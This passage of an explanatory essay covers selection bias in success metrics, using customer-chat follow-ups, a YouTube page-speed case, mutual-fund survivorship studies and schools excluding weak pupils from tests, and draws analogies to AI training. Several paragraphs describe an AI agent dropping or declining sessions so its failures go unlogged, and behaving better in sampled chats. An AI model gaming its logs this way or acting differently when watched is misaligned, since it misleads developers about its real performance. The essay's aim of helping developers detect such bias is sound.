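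Some customers won't answer, so the sample will also have missing outcomes. Suppose only 60 of the 100 respond, and 45 of them say the chat worked. If none of the other 40 had their problem solved, the success rate across all chats is 58%, and if all of them did, it is 74%. This range is much narrower than the 40–80% without a follow-up, although chance variation in a sample of 100 adds a few points of uncertainty. The vendor could narrow it further by trying harder to reach a random subset of those who didn't respond.

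Asking customers as they leave, as in *Leaving So Soon*, reaches them while they remember the chat, but they may not yet know whether the advice worked. Asking again a few days later would cover those cases. The business could also search its email, telephone and order records for the same customers, which would find the people Intercom's correction misses, even if they don't reply to questions.

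The vendor should choose the sample at random and hide the choice from the agent, or the agent could learn to behave better in the sampled chats. It should also contact a few customers who confirmed a resolution, since "Ok thanks" may only be politeness. Cursor could do the same for sessions that its filters discard, by asking a small share of the programmers whether Composer finished the work.

### When a better product looks worse

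An improvement can also bring missing users back into the data and make the average look worse. *Page Weight Matters* describes this happening with a lighter version of a YouTube page. Chris Zacharias, who developed the page, let a fraction of YouTube's visitors opt in to it. The average loading time went up, and he nearly abandoned the project after checking the page repeatedly and finding nothing wrong.

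A colleague found the explanation by plotting the data on a map. Traffic had grown disproportionately in Southeast Asia, South America, Africa and remote parts of Siberia, where word had spread that videos were now watchable.

Suppose a page's loading time falls from 5 seconds to 3 for 90 viewers with fast connections, and from 20 minutes to 2 minutes for 10 viewers with slow ones. If the slow viewers used to leave before the page loaded, the recorded average rises from 5 seconds to 14.7, even though the page got faster for everyone. If the log had included their 20-minute loading times, the average would have fallen from 124.5 seconds to 14.7.

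An AI developer may see the same pattern after fixing a crash or a filter. If policy B's logging improved to match policy A's, B's observed success rate would drop from 78.6% to 64.8% even though its work hadn't changed, and a developer who judged the fix by the score alone would reverse it. When Cursor began counting broken tool calls as negative examples, Composer's average reward probably fell too, at least until the model adapted.

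Comparing similar cases avoids the mistake. Zacharias's team could look at each region separately, and a vendor could compare chats about the same kind of question from customers who already used the old version. YouTube could also have measured the share of requested pages that loaded within ten seconds. This measure counts a page that never loads as a failure, so in the example it would stay at 90% when the slow viewers returned. The share of requested pages that loaded within three minutes would rise from 90% to 100%.

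## Observational studies of funds and schools that drop poor results

Investors judge fund managers, and governments judge schools, on averages that often leave out some of the worst results. A fund that does badly may close, and many databases then drop its record. An analyst who finds the old records can correct this survivorship bias. School staff, however, can influence which pupils' scores count, so the people being assessed partly determine which results are missing. Schools are therefore a closer comparison to an AI system that affects its own log.

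### Closed mutual funds

A mutual fund invests money pooled from many people. A company with a failing fund can merge it into another or liquidate it by selling its investments and returning the money. McDonald explains in *Mutual-Fund Math Puts A Sheen on Returns* (2004) that the databases that fund companies and the media generally use then erase the fund's track record.

Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided this problem by following the funds that existed at the end of 1976 until 1993, including those that disappeared. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to calculate its investors' return. They could then compare the survivors with the whole original group. According to Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, they estimated that looking only at survivors overstates annual performance by zero to two percentage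 points.

The later version of that paper, by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), covers 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. The researchers took every possible sample of a given length from these years and calculated average returns with and without the funds that closed before the sample ended. Leaving out those funds raised the average annual return by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, 0.37 in five-year samples, 0.66 in ten-year samples and 1.06 over the full 34 years.

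The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several bad years, not just one. In a short sample, a fund is often still open at the end after a bad year, so its poor return stays in the average. A longer sample leaves more time for the fund to close, which removes its earlier returns from the average too. An AI developer who calculated a success rate only from users who still had accounts would have the same problem, with more bad sessions missing the further back the log went.

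Carhart and colleagues also recorded how the funds left. The returns below are monthly averages, measured against funds with the same investment objective.

| What happened to the fund | Number of funds | Relative monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Still open at the end of 1995 | 1,346 | +0.10% |
| Merged into another fund | 417 | −0.19% |
| Liquidated | 258 | −0.45% |
| Left by its own choice in another way, usually at the manager's request | 14 | −0.18% |
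| Left for unknown reasons, or the database's manager dropped it | 36 | +0.03% |

The funds in the last row did about as well as the average fund, so losing them would barely bias the results. Those whose managers withdrew them did worse, as one would expect if managers prefer to withdraw poor records, but 14 funds are too few to establish that. Mergers and liquidations are much more common, and they have other explanations, such as that investors left and the fund became too small to run at a profit. We therefore can't infer from the size of the bias how many companies closed funds to improve their apparent record.

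Other estimates are similar. Carhart's earlier draft cites estimates of 0.8 and 1.4 points a year. Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* gives 0.60 points for actively managed American share funds from 1991 to 2020. This estimate is based on the median fund's alpha, which is the return left after allowing for the risks the fund took. Dimensional manages funds itself, but its figure is similar to the academic ones.

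All these studies make the correction by finding the missing returns. Carhart and colleagues also tried Heckman's selection model, which adjusts for missing cases statistically, when they examined how funds' performance relates to their characteristics. They warn that a wrongly specified model may be a serious problem there. They could see this because they had the full data to check against, which a developer with crashed sessions usually lacks.

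### Longer suspensions in Florida

The economist David Figlio studied whether Florida schools used suspensions to keep weak pupils from taking the state test. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) describes the data, which cover 41,803 incidents at 504 schools over four years. In every incident the school suspended two pupils, so Figlio could compare their punishments.

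In 60% of cases, one pupil got a longer suspension than the other. Suspensions averaged 2.35 days for lower-achieving pupils and 1.91 days for higher-achieving ones. This gap proves little by itself, because schools punished lower-achieving pupils more harshly throughout the year. Those pupils may have had worse disciplinary records or played a larger part in the incidents.

The gap in suspension length between weak and strong pupils grew substantially during the testing period, and only in the grades where the test had high stakes, which is evidence of gaming. A bad record should lengthen a pupil's suspension in any month and any grade, so it doesn't easily explain this pattern. Weak pupils in those grades may have behaved worse as the test approached, but that explanation has to fit both the timing and the grades.

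Jay Greene, an education researcher who had also studied Florida's tests, accepted the study as valid but told Education Week that the effects it found were relatively minimal. Also, an extra day of suspension changes a school's average only if it makes the pupil miss the test.

The state's education department replied that excluding weak pupils would no longer help schools, because since 2002 it had rewarded them for improvement instead of overall performance. Under that rule, a school has no reason to exclude a low scorer who is catching up, but it could still gain by excluding the pupils whose scores it expected to improve least.

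### Exemptions in Texas

Texas allowed schools to exempt some special-education pupils from its state test. In 1997–98, many of these pupils took the test, but their scores did not affect the school's rating. The scores began to count the next year, and the share of special-education pupils who were exempted, and so had no score, rose from 37.5% to 50%, Education Week (2000) reported.

A comparison of two years can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. Choi tested the explanation with records that link the schooling and later employment of all pupils in Texas public schools between 1994 and 2019. Choi used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in outcomes for a group affected by a reform with the change for another group over the same period. The method is valid if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the reform. Choi found that schools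 granted more exemptions to protect their ratings, mostly to pupils with low past scores. The excluded pupils were later less likely to graduate from high school or to have a job.

Julie Cullen and Randall Reback looked at the incentive more closely, using Texas ratings from the 1990s. A school's rating depended on its overall pass rate and on the pass rates of groups such as Hispanic or low-income pupils. An exemption therefore helped a school much more in a group just below a threshold than in one far above it. Cullen and Reback compared changes in exemption rates between groups within a school, between schools, and between periods with different rating rules. They found that schools used exemptions strategically to a moderate degree. An increase in genuine need for exemptions could explain this result only if it followed the rating thresholds.

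Exclusions could be large at individual schools. According to the Texas Observer, one elementary school in Edinburg rose two rating levels in a year while its share of uncounted pupils went from 4% to 15%. Its special-education exemptions rose from five to 37. A school in Dallas got the top rating, "exemplary", in 2007–08 with 30% of its pupils uncounted. If 90% of the counted pupils at such a school passed, the pass rate among all pupils could be from 63% to 93%. These are striking cases rather than a sample, and they don't prove that the exemptions were unjustified.

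### Special education in Chicago

In 1996, Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Staff at schools that didn't improve could lose their jobs. The scores of many special education pupils didn't count. A school with 14 pupils out of 100 at the norm could therefore escape probation by moving seven of the others into special education, since 14 out of 93 is just over 15%. A school with ten pupils out of 100 at the norm would have to move 34.

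In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) used the city's records on individual pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade. Special education placements were already rising before the policy, so Jacob estimated the trend from 1994 to 1996 and measured how far later placements differed from it. The estimates also adjust for pupils' backgrounds, earlier scores and earlier placements. By 1998, the policy had raised the share of pupils in special education by 1 to 3 percentage points, a relative increase of 14% to 24%.

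Chicago introduced the policy everywhere at once, so another citywide change could have caused the rise. The differences between schools make that less likely. Among sixth graders with low earlier scores, placements rose by 50% in the lowest-achieving schools, by about 32% in the middle group and not at all in the highest. *Causes and Consequences of Special Education Placement* (Cohen, 2007) relies on the same differences between schools, because a school's earlier performance determined how much extra placements could help it avoid sanctions.

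Teachers may also have wanted to protect the pupils. Under the same policy, third, sixth and eighth graders had to pass the tests to move up a grade, and special education could exempt them. But weak pupils faced that rule in every school, so it doesn't easily explain why placements rose most where the school itself was in danger. A better alternative explanation is that high-achieving schools had placed more of their weak pupils in special education before 1996, and other schools were catching up.

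Excluding pupils accounted for little of Chicago's rise in test scores, which was 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in reading and mathematics. In a check on the eighth graders of 1998, Jacob added back pupils whose scores hadn't officially counted, then estimated scores for pupils who had none, and the gains barely changed. Scores on a lower-stakes state test showed no comparable jump. Jacob attributes the difference to skills specific to the city's test and to pupils trying harder on it. Schools can therefore inflate their results by excluding pupils even when most of the measured improvement has other causes.

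### The 95% participation rule

US federal law limits how much a school can gain from missing scores. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, required at least 95% of pupils to take the tests, in the school as a whole and in each sufficiently large group, such as pupils with disabilities. A school that tested fewer missed its annual target.

The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015, also builds the 95% participation requirement into the score. To calculate the proficiency rate, the state divides the number of proficient pupils by 95% of the pupils who should have taken the test or the number who took it, whichever is greater. The count includes pupils in special education, so schools can no longer remove pupils from it by placing them there. The main exception is pupils who attended the school for less than half the year.

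Suppose a school has 200 pupils, of whom 120 would pass, and every absent pupil would have failed.

| Pupils absent | Pupils tested | Passes divided by pupils tested | Rate under the federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 190 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 40 | 160 | 75.0% | 63.2% |

The school's pass rate can rise by 3.2 points if the weakest 5% of its pupils miss the test, but further absences can't raise it more. Once participation is below 95%, the rate falls if a pupil who would have passed is absent.

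The effect of the federal participation rule on schools' behaviour is hard to measure, because the rule applied across the country at once and left no comparable public schools without it. The data from Figlio, Jacob, and Cullen and Reback all come from before 2002. The Texas ratings of 2007–08 show a gap in the rule's earlier version, which was already in force when Texas calculated its own ratings and left many pupils out of them.

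A participation rule can also lead schools to cheat in other ways. TPERN's *TEA Publishes Misleading SSI Document* cites a newspaper report that Texas sought to revoke the certificates of 11 educators in El Paso. The state accused most of them of helping to falsify federal accountability reports, or of knowing about it and doing nothing. Scores can also be missing because parents refuse the tests. New York's education department reported that families refused the state tests for about a fifth of eligible pupils in 2015 and still for about a sixth in 2019, when the new denominator was in use.

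### How far the comparison with AI goes

Excluding a pupil raises a school's expected pass rate whenever that pupil's chance of passing is below the current rate. The same p-below-b condition applies when training leads an AI system to drop sessions. Choi found that exemptions went to pupils with low past scores, which is the pattern to look for in an AI system's lost sessions.

The federal denominator would also correct the ranking of policies A, B and C. C has the highest observed rate, but dividing logged successes by 95% of the sessions started gives 56.7% for C and 61.9% for A and B. A 5% allowance is too generous for a good AI system, though, because one that succeeds 90% of the time could leave half its failures out of the log without penalty. A developer whose server counts every session doesn't need the allowance that schools need for children who fall ill.

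The count also has to be taken before the party being assessed can change who or what is included. Chicago schools held back more pupils in grades that the promotion rule didn't cover, which delayed their entry into the grades it did cover. Compared with 1993–95, the share held back in 1997 was twice as high in second grade and 2.5 to 3 times as high in fourth, fifth and seventh. A list of everyone enrolled in third grade would miss a pupil held back in second. Similarly, if an AI agent can decline or postpone a task before the server records a start, the developer should count users' requests rather than recorded starts.

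School staff can read a new rule and plan how to get around it, as the first-year jump in Texas exemptions suggests. Some will refuse to do so because they care about their pupils or could lose their jobs or certificates. An AI policy doesn't need to plan ahead, but it has to drop some sessions by chance before training can reinforce the habit. The threat of punishment doesn't restrain it unless the punishment affects its training updates. It can also learn much faster than a school, which gets only one set of results a year.
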